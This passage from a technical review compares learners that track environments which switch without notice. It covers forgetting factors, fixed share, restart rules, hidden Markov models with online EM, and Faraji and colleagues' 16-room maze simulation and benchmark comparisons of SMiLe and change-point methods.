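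In Jiang and Bodenham's simulations with a change after 1,000 steps, the forgetting factor stays close to 1, drops soon after the change and then recovers. The user still has to choose the step size and the lowest and highest λ allowed, but these choices matter less than the choice of a fixed λ would.

### Forgetting only what has changed

A switch may affect only part of what the learner knows. *Online Change-Point Detection in Linear Regression with Autoregressive Errors* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that predicts one quantity from several others and must estimate both the coefficients and the size of the remaining noise. The paper uses the term "posterior inertia" for the tendency of a long history to outweigh new data. If only the noise has changed, resetting everything would throw away good coefficients.

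The learner processes the data in batches. Before each batch, it splits every version of its belief into four. One keeps everything, one discounts the coefficients, one discounts the noise, and one discounts both. It weights each version by its prior probability and by how well it explains the batch, then keeps only the few most likely. Discounting multiplies the information from earlier batches by a factor below 1 instead of erasing it. For the noise, discounting lowers the confidence in the old average but leaves the average unchanged, since the noise may go up or down.

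In simulations, this learner raised few false alarms in stable periods and accurately distinguished the two types of change. It assumes that changes fall between batches and that the correlation between successive errors never jumps. In a building with many rooms, the same idea would let a learner forget one room's counts and keep the rest.

### Fixed share

Some methods have guarantees that hold for every possible sequence of observations. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) considers a learner that combines the predictions of several experts, which may be any prediction rules. The paper compares the learner's loss with the loss of an observer who divides the sequence into segments in hindsight and picks the best expert for each.

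Under plain Bayes' rule, the learner that considers only "always A" and "always B" takes about as long to recover from a stay in A as the stay lasted. After each update, Herbster and Warmuth's fixed-share method takes a fraction h of every expert's weight and divides the collected weight equally among all the experts.

With h = 0.01, neither candidate's weight falls below 0.005. After a long run of left exits, the learner gives the left door a probability of 0.896. Three right exits in a row lower this to 0.86, then 0.63, then 0.25. The exact learner still gave the left door 0.44 after three right exits. This learner adjusts faster because it already knows the probabilities of both environments and only has to identify the present one.

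Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, show that fixed share is ordinary Bayesian learning with a prior over sequences of experts. Under this prior, the best expert changes with probability h at each step, and the learner draws the next one at random. The guarantee does not require this prior to be true. Just as for the exact learner, the probability of the whole sequence is at least the term for the best segmentation. The extra loss is therefore at most

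(number of segments) × ln(number of experts) − (number of switches) × ln h − (number of steps without a switch) × ln(1 − h)

With two experts and h = 0.01, each switch adds about 5.3 nats to the loss. Over 20 stays of 100 visits each, the total is at most 121 nats, or 0.06 per visit, compared with about 0.37 per visit for the naive learner.

A wrong h adds loss in proportion to the number of steps. Koolen and de Rooij bound this added loss by the number of steps times the KL divergence between the best switching rate in hindsight and the chosen one. If the best rate is 0.01, choosing 0.1 adds at most 143 nats over 2,000 visits, and choosing 0.001 adds at most 28. With the right h, the extra loss grows only with the number of switches times the logarithm of the average time between them, plus a term for specifying the experts.

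Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* shows that the learner can tune h as it goes. This adds the same loss as learning the bias of a coin, at most 7.6 nats over 2,000 visits, and needs memory that grows with the number of steps. Koolen and de Rooij avoid choosing a fixed rate by letting the switching rate decrease over time.

### Restarting, and the cost of a missed switch

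Fixed share needs a list of experts. A learner without one can keep a running average and restart it when the data seem to have changed. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) studies how well this can work. The learner sees independent noisy numbers whose true average jumps at unknown times. It knows a limit on the size of the noise, but not the number of jumps or the length of the sequence. The jumps may be arbitrarily small or close together, but their size must have some finite limit, which the learner does not know.

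Before each prediction, the learner splits the data since its last restart into an earlier and a later part, in every possible way. For each split, it computes the difference between the two averages, adjusted for noise and for the amount of data in each part. If the largest difference passes a threshold, the learner restarts and keeps only the latest observation. The threshold rises slowly, so that the expected number of false alarms over all time stays below a chosen limit.

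If the learner misses a jump, its reference average mixes two regimes, as the naive learner's does. For example, after 100 visits in A and 10 in B, its average is about 0.83. When the room returns to A, the return to 0.9 looks like a jump of 0.07 instead of 0.8, so each visit gives about 120 times less evidence of a switch. Missing this return does little harm, since the average is already close to 0.9, but with more than two environments, a mixed reference can hide a switch that matters. Gafni and colleagues call this endogenous confounding and prove that their rule limits the damage. Old data can distort the average for long only if the evidence for the missed jump was weak.

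They show that their learner's total squared error grows at most in proportion to the number of stays times the logarithm of the total time, plus a fixed amount for each jump. They also prove that no learner can do much better in the worst case, where the error must grow at least with the number of stays times the logarithm of their average length. It is an open question whether a learner that knows neither the number of jumps nor the total time can close the gap between these two bounds. If the number of jumps grows in proportion to time, as with a constant hazard rate, no learner's error per step can shrink to zero. *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2025) gives a related guarantee for spotting anomalies, using copies of a learner that restart at different intervals.

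The restarting learner's error grows logarithmically, so it eventually falls below that of a fixed forgetting factor, which grows as a square root, but this may take very long stays. Suppose the two-exit learner uses Gafni and colleagues' rule with an expected total of at most 0.05 false alarms. After 100 visits in A, it needs about 18 visits in B to notice the first switch. Around visit 1,000 it needs about 35, because the threshold has risen. This delay adds a total squared error of about 10 to 17 per stay, compared with 2.8 for a constant λ of 0.8. If the stays lasted a million visits, the restarting learner's error would be about 40 per stay, and that of the best constant λ would be about 240.

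## Keeping a separate memory for each environment

Discounting helps a learner follow a switch from A to B, but it also removes what the learner knew about A. If A returns, the learner has to relearn A's probabilities.

In the two-exit room this waste is small. A learner that restarts from Beta(1, 1) loses about 2 nats over a stay of 100 visits, compared with one that already knows the probability of a left exit. The learner has far more to relearn in the maze of Faraji and colleagues, where each room has four neighbours but the learner starts out considering all 15 other rooms as possible neighbours. If each door opens three times during a stay, the learner loses about 12 nats relearning one room and nearly 200 relearning all sixteen.

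A learner that remembered both layouts would only have to recognise the current one. Room 6 leads to rooms 2, 5, 7 and 10 in one layout and to rooms 1, 3, 10 and 13 in the other, so a single step from room 6 is enough to tell the layouts apart three times out of four.

### One table per environment

The standard model for such a learner is a hidden Markov model. It has a table of outcome or transition probabilities for each environment, and a probability of switching from each environment to each of the others. The model is called "hidden" because the learner cannot see which environment it is in, and "Markov" because the next environment depends only on the present one.

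Suppose the learner knows both tables for the two-exit room, and knows that the hazard rate h is 0.01 in each direction. Its belief about the environment is then a single number, the probability of B, which it updates in two steps on every visit. Before the door opens, it allows for a switch:

P(B before exit) = (1 − h) × P(B) + h × P(A)

After the exit, it applies Bayes' rule:

P(B after exit) = P(B before exit) × p(exit | B) ÷ p(exit)

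Statisticians call this procedure filtering. A right exit multiplies the odds of B by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and a left exit divides them by 9. The table shows three right exits after a long stay in A.

| Right exits in a row | P(B) before the exit | P(B) after the exit | Estimate for left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

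The exact learner that expected a new θ after every switch was still at 0.44 after the same three exits, because it had to estimate the new probability from three observations, while this learner only has to choose between 0.9 and 0.1.

Fast recognition also allows quick recovery from false alarms. If the three right exits were a coincidence and the room is still in A, two left exits bring the probability of B back down to 0.09. The fixed-share method performs the same calculation when its experts are "always A" and "always B". It shares the collected weight equally between the two experts, so half of each expert's contribution returns to it, and an h of 0.01 corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.005.

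The estimate for the left door falls from 0.90 to 0.18 without any change to either table. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, call this "apparent learning", as opposed to "proper learning", which creates or changes a memory. Someone who saw only the learner's predictions could mistake one for the other.

### Learning the tables while using them

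A learner that doesn't know the tables must work out which exits happened in A to fill in A's table, but it needs the tables to do that.

Exact Bayesian learning would consider every way of dividing the past exits between the environments. After 1,000 left and 1,000 right exits in a single room, about two million combinations of counts and current environment are possible, and each additional room multiplies this number.

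Expectation-maximisation is a cheaper approximation. It starts from guessed tables and repeats two steps:

1. Using the present tables, it computes the probability of each environment on each past visit.
2. It re-estimates the tables from weighted counts, so that an exit with a probability of 0.8 of being in B adds 0.8 to B's counts and 0.2 to A's.

The original method goes through the whole sequence forwards and backwards many times. *Online Learning with Hidden Markov Models* (Mongillo and Deneve, 2008) replaced these passes with a recursion that uses each observation once and does not store it. *Online EM Algorithm for Hidden Markov Models* (Cappé, 2009) extended the method to observations that can take any numerical value.

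Assigning exits to environments is difficult because later exits change the interpretation of earlier ones. In the example, the probability that the first right exit happened in B was only 0.09 at the time, but it rose to 0.81 after two more right exits. A learner that divided each exit between the environments according to its belief at the time would assign 1.5 of the three right exits to B, instead of 2.6.

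The online method therefore keeps two versions of its record, one assuming the present environment is A and the other assuming it is B. After the three right exits, the probability that the first one occurred in B is 0.90 in the version for B and 0.01 in the version for A. Weighting these by the learner's present belief, 0.90 for B and 0.10 for A, gives 0.81. As the belief moves towards B, the combined record of past visits changes too, although the learner has not stored the individual visits.

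On each visit, the learner:

1. computes, for each possible present environment, how likely each environment was on the visit before;
2. averages the old versions of the record using these probabilities, multiplies the result by 1 − η, and adds the latest exit with weight η;
3. updates its belief about the environment by filtering;
4. averages the versions using this belief, and divides each environment's left exits by all its exits to get the new table.

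The step size η (eta) determines how fast the tables change. If η is constant, 1 − η acts as a forgetting factor, so the tables can follow environments that themselves change. This forgetting does less harm than it does in a single table, because during a stay in B the records of A's left exits and of all A's exits shrink in proportion, so A's estimate hardly changes. However, when A returns, its old exits count for less relative to new ones.

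With a constant step, the tables never settle exactly. Cappé shrinks the step as the number of observations n grows, and recommends n^−α with α between 0.5 and 0.8. Steps of 1/n performed badly in simulations. They weight all visits equally, including early ones that the learner interpreted with poor tables.

### Costs and failures

For the maze, the method keeps 2,048 numbers, one for each combination of two successive environments, two rooms and a present environment. A learner with a single table keeps 240. With four environments instead of two, the method would keep 16,384. According to Cappé, the computation per observation grows with the fourth power of the number of environments, so doubling that number multiplies the computation by 16. When the tables are known, the computation for filtering grows only with the square.

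Learning is also slow at the start. Faraji and colleagues kept the tables fixed for the first 2,000 steps while the record built up, and found that the method worked well only from good starting values. They started their estimates of both switch probabilities at 0.1, when the true value was 0.005. Even so, the method took about ten times as long as the SMiLe rule to reach the same accuracy, but was more accurate in the end.

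Starting values matter because the method can get stuck. If both tables start identical, every exit is equally probable under A and B, so no exit is evidence for either. Both tables then approach the same average that the naive learner reaches. Slightly different starting tables can diverge, but only if the learner expects stays to last. If it assumes a hazard rate of 0.5, past exits provide no information about the present environment. Cappé identifies the points at which the method could settle, but does not prove that it reaches the best of them.

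The learner can also have the wrong number of tables. If the room has three environments and the learner keeps only two tables, one table may blend two environments. If the learner keeps three tables for two environments, it may split the visits to A between two of them. Each of those tables then reflects only part of the evidence about A, and chance differences between them can look like differences between environments.

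Learning is slower when different environments produce overlapping observations. Cappé simulated a process with two hidden states that produced numbers centred at 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Even a filter with the correct parameters identified the wrong state 10.3% of the time. The original method needed about 50 passes through the data to reach decent estimates. Compared with those 50 passes, the online method did worse on 500 or 2,000 observations and better on 8,000 or more.

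### Adding an environment when none fits

Usually nobody tells the learner how many environments there are. Tabas, Fiser and colleagues (2026) write in *Structuring the World* that the learner has to infer whether the environment has changed, whether the present one is new, and if not, which old one has returned.

Gershman, Radulescu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Computations Underlying the Dynamics of Memory Updating*, use a prior that does not fix the number of environments in advance. Before each observation, every known environment gets a weight equal to the number of observations assigned to it so far. The latest environment gets an extra weight β, because environments tend to persist, and a new one gets the weight α. Each environment's prior probability is its weight divided by the total.

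This prior is a version of the Chinese restaurant process, a way of describing a Dirichlet process. It favours having few environments, and it favours the ones the learner has met often. After 100 observations in one environment, with α = 1 and β = 0, the prior probability of a new environment is 1/101.

The learner then multiplies each probability by how well that environment predicted the observation. In the number task, where the learner expects numbers around 150, the number 200 is about 22,000 times more probable under a new environment than under the old one. This makes the odds about 220 to 1 in favor of a new environment, so the learner opens a second memory at once. In a simulation, Gershman and colleagues' learner caught up one observation after a jump, while an ordinary Kalman filter took much longer.

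The same learner would fail in the two-exit room. To save computation, it keeps only the most probable assignment of past observations to environments. At Beta(91, 11), a right exit is only 4.64 times more probable under a new environment, which gives odds of 0.046 for a new environment. The learner therefore assigns the exit to A and adds it to A's counts, which slightly lowers the odds at the next right exit. It never creates a second memory, however many right exits follow, and becomes a naive learner. To detect a switch from evidence that builds up over several exits, it would have to keep track of several possible assignments.

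Heald and colleagues built a model to explain how people adapt their movements to different objects. The model always includes a "novel context" among the candidate contexts. It creates a new memory with a probability equal to that of the novel context, and updates each existing memory in proportion to the probability that its context is active. The model can also use sensory cues. If a lamp in the two-exit room is lit on 80% of visits in B and 20% in A, a lit lamp multiplies the odds of B over A by four before any door opens.

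Whether a learner forms a new memory depends on how abruptly the environment changes. Gershman and colleagues simulated a learner that saw a series of values between 0 and 1. When the values rose steadily, the learner assigned nearly all of them to one environment. When the same values came in scrambled order, it inferred two environments. A room that drifted slowly from A's probabilities to B's could therefore overwrite the memory of A, even in a learner designed to keep it.

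### Erasing or storing

In these models, a learner erases an old memory if it decides that the old environment is still active, and stores a new one if it decides that the environment has changed. For example, an animal might learn that a light predicts a shock, and then see the light many times without one. Older theories of conditioning treat this as unlearning. In *The computational nature of memory modification*, the animal may instead infer a new hidden cause for the harmless lights, and the old association survives. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* reports a procedure that does erase the original memory, a result that models of this kind do not explain. People store and reuse contexts in the experiments of Heald and colleagues, but they don't do so in every task.

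Keeping a separate table for each environment helps only if environments recur. Over 20 stays of 100 visits each, the exact learner that expects a new θ after each switch has a bound of 200 nats, of which up to 92 come from learning 20 separate values. An exact learner with two tables has only two values to learn, which adds at most 14 nats, so its bound is 122. If every stay brought a new value of θ, it would need 20 tables and the advantage would disappear.

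In *Discrete state-space active inference in nonstationary environments*, Pancham (2021) tested forgetting in a simulated grid where the wind changed direction in a repeating cycle. A constant forgetting rate made the agent slower to reach its goal. A memory window helped when the agent could reach the goal within one trial, and otherwise made no difference. Pancham suggests switching between stored models instead, but tested only methods of forgetting.

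There must also be few environments relative to how much each one takes to learn. With K equally likely environments, identifying the one that has returned takes up to ln(K − 1) nats more per switch than it does with two. For ten environments this is 2.2 nats, about as much as relearning the left door's probability from nothing. In the maze, where relearning takes nearly 200 nats, recalling one of a million layouts would add only 14, though it would need enormous memory and computation.

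Finally, the environments must differ clearly. If the left door opened with probability 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, a right exit would multiply the odds of B by only 1.5, and the learner would typically need more than 50 visits to recognise a switch. Recognising it would also help little, because predicting 0.5 throughout would increase the learner's loss by only 2 nats per stay of 100 visits.

Environments may differ in some ways and be alike in others. If a switch changes only two rooms in a building, a learner with separate tables must learn all the other rooms twice. The neural network in *Reconciling shared versus context-specific information in a neural network model* stores common structure in its connection weights and uses a separate context vector for each inferred environment. In simulations, it learned what the environments shared without overwriting what it had learned earlier.

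## The maze simulation

Faraji and colleagues simulated a maze that switched between two layouts. They used it to compare a learner that discounts old beliefs, a learner with a separate table for each environment, and a naive learner.

### Two layouts of the same rooms

The maze has 16 rooms, which the learner can tell apart by colour or a similar label. Each room has four doors. At every step one door opens at random, each with probability 0.25, and the learner moves through it. The learner doesn't choose its route or earn any reward, so it only has to learn which rooms lead to which.

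Mazes A and B contain the same rooms in different positions. Faraji (2016), in *Learning with Surprise*, draws them as two grids:

| Row | Maze A | Maze B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 3, 5, 13 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 7, 4, 8 |
| 3 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 9, 15, 12, 14 |
| 4 | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 10, 11, 16, 2 |

Doors at the edge of a grid lead to the opposite edge, so room 1 in maze A leads to rooms 2, 4, 5 and 13.

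Each maze allows only 64 of the 240 possible transitions between its 16 rooms. The two mazes in this pair share 16 transitions, which is typical, since a random rearrangement would preserve about 17 on average. Rooms 1, 5 and 13 change all their neighbours in a switch, while room 10 keeps three of its four. Just after a switch, about three in four steps are ones that the old maze did not allow.

In the main run, the maze switches with probability 0.005 per step in either direction, without notice. It stays in one state for 200 steps on average, so a run of 20,000 steps contains about 100 stays, and the learner visits each room 12 or 13 times per stay.

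### The three learners

The naive learner keeps a Dirichlet count for each of the 240 transitions. By the end of the run it has left each room about 1,250 times, so another visit changes its estimates by less than 0.001.

The SMiLe learner also keeps 240 counts. Faraji and colleagues start them all at 1 and set m, which controls how readily the learner changes its beliefs, to 0.1.

By the rule's formulas, every door has a confidence-corrected surprise of 0.54 nats on the first visit to a room. Once the learner has correctly assigned a probability of 0.25 to each of the four neighbours, the surprise is 0.39 for an expected door and 0.74 for a door to a room the learner had ruled out. The adaptation rate γ differs much less, at 0.18 for the expected door and 0.22 for the other. In the plots in Faraji's thesis, the smoothed γ also stays in a narrow band, roughly 0.17 to 0.20.

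The expectation-maximisation learner has the correct model of the task, with one table for each maze. Faraji and colleagues adapted the online method of Mongillo and Deneve so that the next room depends on the present room as well as on the maze. They started the switch probabilities at 0.1, which they call very close to the true value, although it is twenty times too high. They report that the method took even longer to learn without this starting value.

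### The error measure

The error in maze A is the average squared gap between the estimated and true transition probabilities:

E_A = sum over all pairs of rooms of (estimate − true probability in A)² ÷ 256

The divisor counts all 16 × 16 pairs, including the 16 transitions from a room to itself, which never occur. The error in maze B is defined the same way. The table shows the error of some simple estimates while the learner is in maze A.

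| Estimate | Error for the pair of mazes above | Error if no room kept a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| The same probability for all 15 other rooms | 0.0115 | 0.0115 |
| Exactly maze B | 0.0234 | 0.0313 |
| The average of A and B | 0.0059 | 0.0078 |

A learner that is sure of the wrong maze has about twice the error of one that knows nothing. An error of 0.002 corresponds to estimates such as 0.34, 0.34, 0.16 and 0.16 for the four neighbours of every room, when the correct value for each is 0.25.

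### What the learners reached

The naive learner's estimates approached (A + B)/2, as expected from the law of large numbers when both mazes receive equal shares of visits. If no room has a neighbour in common between the two mazes, the average gives a probability of 1/8 to each of eight next rooms. The true probability is 1/4 for four of these and 0 for the other four, so all eight estimates are wrong by 1/8. The squared errors add up to 8/64 per starting room and 2 over all 16, and dividing by the 256 entries in the matrix gives a mean squared error of 0.0078. For the pair of mazes in the thesis, a quarter of these errors disappear, which leaves 0.0059.

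The naive learner's error is the same in both mazes because the average is equally far from each. The error therefore hardly changes when the maze switches, and more data cannot reduce it.

The SMiLe learner's error in maze A fell below 0.002 in fewer than 1,000 steps, after about five stays. In the plots from late in the run, surprise and γ jump after each switch, and the error in the new maze then falls quickly. The entropy of the learner's belief, which measures its uncertainty, rises for a few steps and then declines. This change is small because the belief never narrows much under this rule. By the formulas, the belief about a fully learned room has an entropy only 0.13 nats below that of the flat starting belief.

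Faraji and colleagues also show the learner's estimated transition probabilities 100 steps after a switch, which closely resemble those of the current maze. However, each picture averages the estimates over many switches, which cancels most of their random error. The pictures show that the estimates tend to move towards the right maze, but not how accurate they are after any one switch.

The reported error of 0.002 probably overstates the learner's usual accuracy too. With γ near 0.18, its estimate for a room is about as noisy as a frequency computed from ten visits. That noise would give an average error of roughly 0.004 even if the maze never switched, so 0.002 seems to be a low point in a fluctuating curve. The naive learner's error of 0.0059 is still worse, but by a smaller margin than the reported figures suggest.

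In *Surprise-modulated belief update*, Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner report that the expectation-maximisation learner reached 0.002 only after 10,000 steps. The initial 2,000 steps with fixed tables account for only a fifth of that time. Late in the run, however, it adapted to each switch faster and more accurately than the SMiLe learner.

| Learner | Steps until the error in A first falls to 0.002 | Late in the run |
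|---|---|---|
| Naive | Never, with equal shares | Stays near the average of the two mazes |
| SMiLe | Fewer than 1,000 | Adapts after every switch, with some remaining error |
| Expectation-maximisation | About 10,000 | Adapts fastest and most accurately |

The method starts slowly because it spends most of the 10,000 steps working out which transitions belong to which maze. A learner that always knew which maze it was in could count transitions separately for each. It would need about 23 visits to every room in each maze, or 750 steps in total, to bring its average error down to 0.002.

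### Varying the stays and the shares

These results could depend on how long the maze stays the same and how the learner's time is divided between A and B, so Faraji and colleagues varied the average stay in A and the share of time spent there. For each combination in a grid of these values, they ran 20 simulations of 20,000 steps, each with a new random arrangement of maze B. They measured the error in A 64 steps after each switch from B to A, leaving out stays that ended sooner.

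They chose 64 steps because that is the fewest in which all 64 transitions could occur. A learner moving at random sees only about 40 different transitions in that time and visits each room about four times. With γ at 0.2, the old maze still has 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the weight in the SMiLe learner's estimates after four visits. This learner is therefore still adjusting when the measurement is made.

The naive learner's error depended almost entirely on the share of time it spent in A, and hardly at all on how long each stay lasted. This also follows from the averaging. If the learner spends a share w of its time in A, its estimates are off by (1 − w) times the difference between the two mazes, so its squared error is proportional to (1 − w)². The table shows the long-run values for a typical rearrangement, which preserves 17 transitions.

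| Share of time in A | Naive learner's error in A | Naive learner's error in B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0186 | 0.0002 |
| 25% | 0.0129 | 0.0014 |
| 50% | 0.0057 | 0.0057 |
| 75% | 0.0014 | 0.0129 |
| 90% | 0.0002 | 0.0186 |

The SMiLe and expectation-maximisation learners both adapted quickly even when A took up a fairly small share of the time, whereas the naive learner failed badly. When A took up more than about 70% of the time, the naive learner's error in A was below 0.002, lower than the SMiLe learner's at its best. But the naive learner made a large error whenever the maze switched to B.

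The results for short stays rest on less evidence. When stays in A average 200 steps, 73% of them last at least 64 steps. With a switch probability of 0.1, the highest the task allows, stays average 10 steps and only about one in 850 lasts that long.

### Limits of the design

The simulation clearly shows that ignoring switches leads to an average and that forgetting helps. It provides less evidence that the forgetting works because it depends on surprise. Since γ varies only between about 0.18 and 0.22 in the maze, the SMiLe learner behaves almost like one with a constant forgetting rate. The SMiLe rule did better than constant rates on a different task, in which the learner tracks a shifting mean, but Faraji and colleagues did not include a constant rate in the maze comparison. They also set m by hand rather than searching for the best value, so a different m might have led to a lower error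 or a faster response.

The maze also suits the rule because all four real neighbours of a room have the same probability, so there are no differences among them for the SMiLe learner's bias towards rare outcomes to distort.

Random movement also simplifies the task, because the learner visits every room equally often in both mazes. The simulation therefore cannot show how much the naive learner's blend would differ from room to room if the learner chose its own route.

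Squared error also penalises estimates close to zero only lightly. After a stay of 200 steps in A, the SMiLe learner gives a neighbour that exists only in B a probability of around 0.02, so its log loss on the first step to that room after a switch is about 4 nats. The naive learner gives the same room a probability of 1/8, for a log loss of 2.1 nats. Under log loss, the naive learner would therefore do better on the first steps after a switch, and the comparison over a whole stay could be different.

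The simulation did not include an exact change-point learner, although the run-length algorithm of Adams and MacKay was already available. A comparison with an exact learner would have shown how much accuracy the simpler rule loses.

*Fast adaptation to rule switching using neuronal surprise* (Barry and Gerstner, 2024) fills part of this gap with a similar task. The task also has 16 rooms with four neighbours each, but every switch brings a new random arrangement, and old ones are unlikely to return. The probability of a switch was 0.001 per step. Barry and Gerstner built a network of simulated neurons whose connections change faster when the network's own activity signals surprise. In runs of 10,000 steps, it learned faster after a switch and reached a lower error than the same network with the best constant learning rate. The run-length algorithm and Variational SMiLe both did slightly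 better than the network. This is better evidence for the value of using surprise than the original maze provides, but it concerns a different learner, whose settings Barry and Gerstner optimised for each version of the task.

The original simulation has only two mazes, and both keep returning. This favours expectation-maximisation, which is given the number of mazes and can reuse its tables. The SMiLe rule would compare better with more mazes, because its computational requirements do not depend on their number.

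Barry and Gerstner also tested layouts that return. They gave their network five separate modules, each able to store one set of transition probabilities, and switched among four sets. At each step, only the module with the smallest prediction error learned. When a known set returned, the network went back to the module that had stored it after only a brief rise in error. The fifth module remained empty. To work well, the network needed at least as many modules as sets.

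## Contests between learners on artificial and real data

The maze comparison left out two learners, an exact change-point learner and one with a constant forgetting rate. Researchers have tested both against SMiLe and similar rules on simpler tasks, where the learner estimates a mean or a few probabilities that occasionally jump. A computer generates the observations, so the researchers know the true value at every step and can measure each learner's error directly.

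### Tracking a jumping mean

Faraji and colleagues simulated a task in which the learner sees one number per step and estimates the mean of the distribution that produced it. The distribution has a standard deviation of 4, and its mean jumps to a new value between −20 and 20 with a hazard rate of 0.066. They compared SMiLe with a delta rule that has a constant learning rate and with a rule that Nassar and colleagues published in 2010. The 2010 rule approximates exact Bayesian learning and needs a known or estimated hazard rate.

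Faraji and colleagues repeated the test at several hazard rates, each time searching for the constant fraction that gave the delta rule the smallest error. The best fraction rose with the hazard rate, but SMiLe still made smaller errors than the delta rule. SMiLe did slightly worse than the approximate Bayesian rule, but the difference was statistically significant only at the very low hazard rate of 0.01.

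SMiLe benefits more from surprise here than in the maze, where its adaptation rate hardly varied. A jump of 16, which is typical for this range, is four standard deviations. With m = 0.1, such a jump gives an adaptation rate of 0.67, three times the rate for an error of one standard deviation.

SMiLe is weak at low hazard rates because its belief never narrows. By the rule's formula, its estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 2 however long the mean stays constant, as if it were an average of only four observations. This gives a squared error of about 4. A learner told about every jump would have an average squared error of 3.1 at a hazard rate of 0.066 and 0.7 at 0.01. SMiLe's disadvantage is therefore small when jumps are frequent and much larger when the mean stays constant long enough for other learners to become accurate.

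### Two tasks, 72 settings

Liakoni and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. In their Gaussian task the learner again tracks a mean, and every change draws the new mean from a normal distribution centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. They tested 30 settings, combining five noise levels from 0.1 to 5 with six hazard rates from 0.0001 to 0.1. In their other task the learner estimates the probabilities of five outcomes. They tested 42 settings of this task, combining seven levels of randomness, from nearly certain outcomes to nearly even odds, with the same six hazard rates.

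Each learner's free parameter was first tuned for each setting. The learners then ran on ten new sequences of 100,000 steps, or a million steps where changes were rarest. The score is the learner's mean squared error minus that of the exact Bayesian learner. For scale, a learner that always guessed 0 on the Gaussian task would have an error of 1 before the subtraction.

| Learner | Beliefs in memory | Gaussian task | Five-outcome task |
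|---|---|---|---|
| Particle filter | 20 | Close to exact; worst score 0.033 | Close to exact; worst score 0.0048 |
| The most probable run lengths | 20 | Close to exact, except with much noise and rare changes | Among the best four |
| Fearnhead and Liu's random discarding | 20 | Good overall; worst score 0.061 | Best; worst score 0.00008 |
| Variational SMiLe | 1 | Among the three best worst scores | Fourth |
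| Rule adapted from Nassar and colleagues (2012) | 1 | Among the three best worst scores | Not applicable |
| Rule adapted from Nassar and colleagues (2010) | 1 | Good only with little noise | Not applicable |
| Constant forgetting | 1 | Worse as noise and hazard rate rise | Behind the best four |
| SMiLe | 1 | Good just after a change, poor later | One of the two worst |

Variational SMiLe and the 2012 rule performed best among the learners that keep a single belief. In the Gaussian task they did nearly as well as the particle filter while using a small fraction of its memory. Variational SMiLe was sometimes slightly better than the particle filter just after a change and slightly worse later.

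The scores do not distinguish learners that perform almost equally well. In some settings, the learner with 20 run lengths appeared to beat exact Bayesian learning, which is impossible on average. Liakoni and colleagues attribute this to the finite number of steps.

### Why the losers lose

The particle filter and the learner with 20 run lengths both perform poorly when the noise is 5 and changes are rare. A typical jump then provides about 0.04 nats of evidence per observation. At a hazard rate of 0.0001, the learner needs about 9.2 nats, or roughly 230 observations, to overcome the prior odds against a change.

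The learner with 20 run lengths may well drop the correct one long before then, because its relative weight only about doubles in 20 observations. The particle filter has a different difficulty, which is that each particle starts afresh with a probability of only about 0.0001 per step, so 20 particles produce a fresh start about once in 500 steps. But the filter chooses at random which hypotheses to keep, so it does not systematically discard young ones. It performed better than the fixed cut in these settings.

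Fearnhead and Liu's method also discards at random, and it did well with high noise. Its worst score on the Gaussian task, 0.061, came in a setting that looks easy, with noise of 0.1 and a hazard rate of 0.1. A learner that just repeated the latest observation would have a total squared error of 0.01 there. Adding more run lengths made the method worse. Liakoni and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive, but they found that small errors from the resampling step sometimes accumulated. The method won on the task with five outcomes, so neither task alone would have given a fair picture of it.

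With constant forgetting, adapting faster makes the estimate noisier, as in the two-exit room. When the noise is 0.1, this matters little because even the latest observation alone is a good estimate.

SMiLe probably does poorly on the five-outcome task because its Dirichlet counts never add up to more than 6 and no count exceeds 2. Even if one outcome is certain, the mean of the belief gives it a probability of at most 1/3 and leaves 1/6 for each of the other four. The squared errors then add up to 0.56, close to the largest error that Liakoni and colleagues report for SMiLe and the learner with one run length, which is 0.53 above the exact learner's. In the maze, SMiLe avoided this problem by predicting from the peak of its belief instead of the mean, so much of the failure may come from how the estimate is read off and not from the update rule.

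All of these tests favour the exact learner and its approximations because the data come from the model of change that those learners assume, with a constant hazard rate and a new value after every switch. Old environments never return, so the tasks can't be used to evaluate learners that keep a separate memory for each environment.

### When the assumed hazard rate is wrong

Liakoni and colleagues also tuned each learner for one hazard rate, 0.04 or 0.004, and then changed the true rate without retuning. They measured how much larger each learner's error was than that of an exact learner that knew the true rate.

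On the Gaussian task with noise of 0.1, the learner with 20 run lengths, when tuned to a change rate of 0.04, was about as robust to a different true rate as the exact learner. The particle filter, Variational SMiLe and the 2012 rule were nearly as robust. The errors of SMiLe and constant forgetting also hardly depended on the true rate, but they were much larger throughout. Fearnhead and Liu's method was the least robust. Tuning to 0.004 made all of these learners, and the exact one, perform worse if changes came more often than that.

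With noise of 5, the learners ranked differently. Fearnhead and Liu's method became very robust, while the learner with 20 run lengths fluctuated a lot when tuned to a change rate of 0.004. When tuned to 0.04 in a world that changed less often, SMiLe and constant forgetting beat every other learner, even the exact one.

Liakoni and colleagues suggest that a learner with a constant rate can beat the exact learner here because the best constant rate in so much noise forgets almost nothing. For a learner that starts afresh, one observation with noise of 5 reduces the variance of its belief by only 4%. A long memory is therefore the right choice at a hazard rate of 0.04, and it suits an environment that changes less often even better. An exact learner that assumes too high a hazard rate keeps expecting changes that do not come and discards useful observations. Exact updating is best only if the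 learner's assumptions, including the hazard rate, are right.

Across settings, the exact learner and the learner with 20 run lengths usually had smaller extra errors, while the particle filter and Variational SMiLe had more predictable ones. Results on the five-outcome task were similar, except that Fearnhead and Liu's method was very robust there.

### A drone that drops its load

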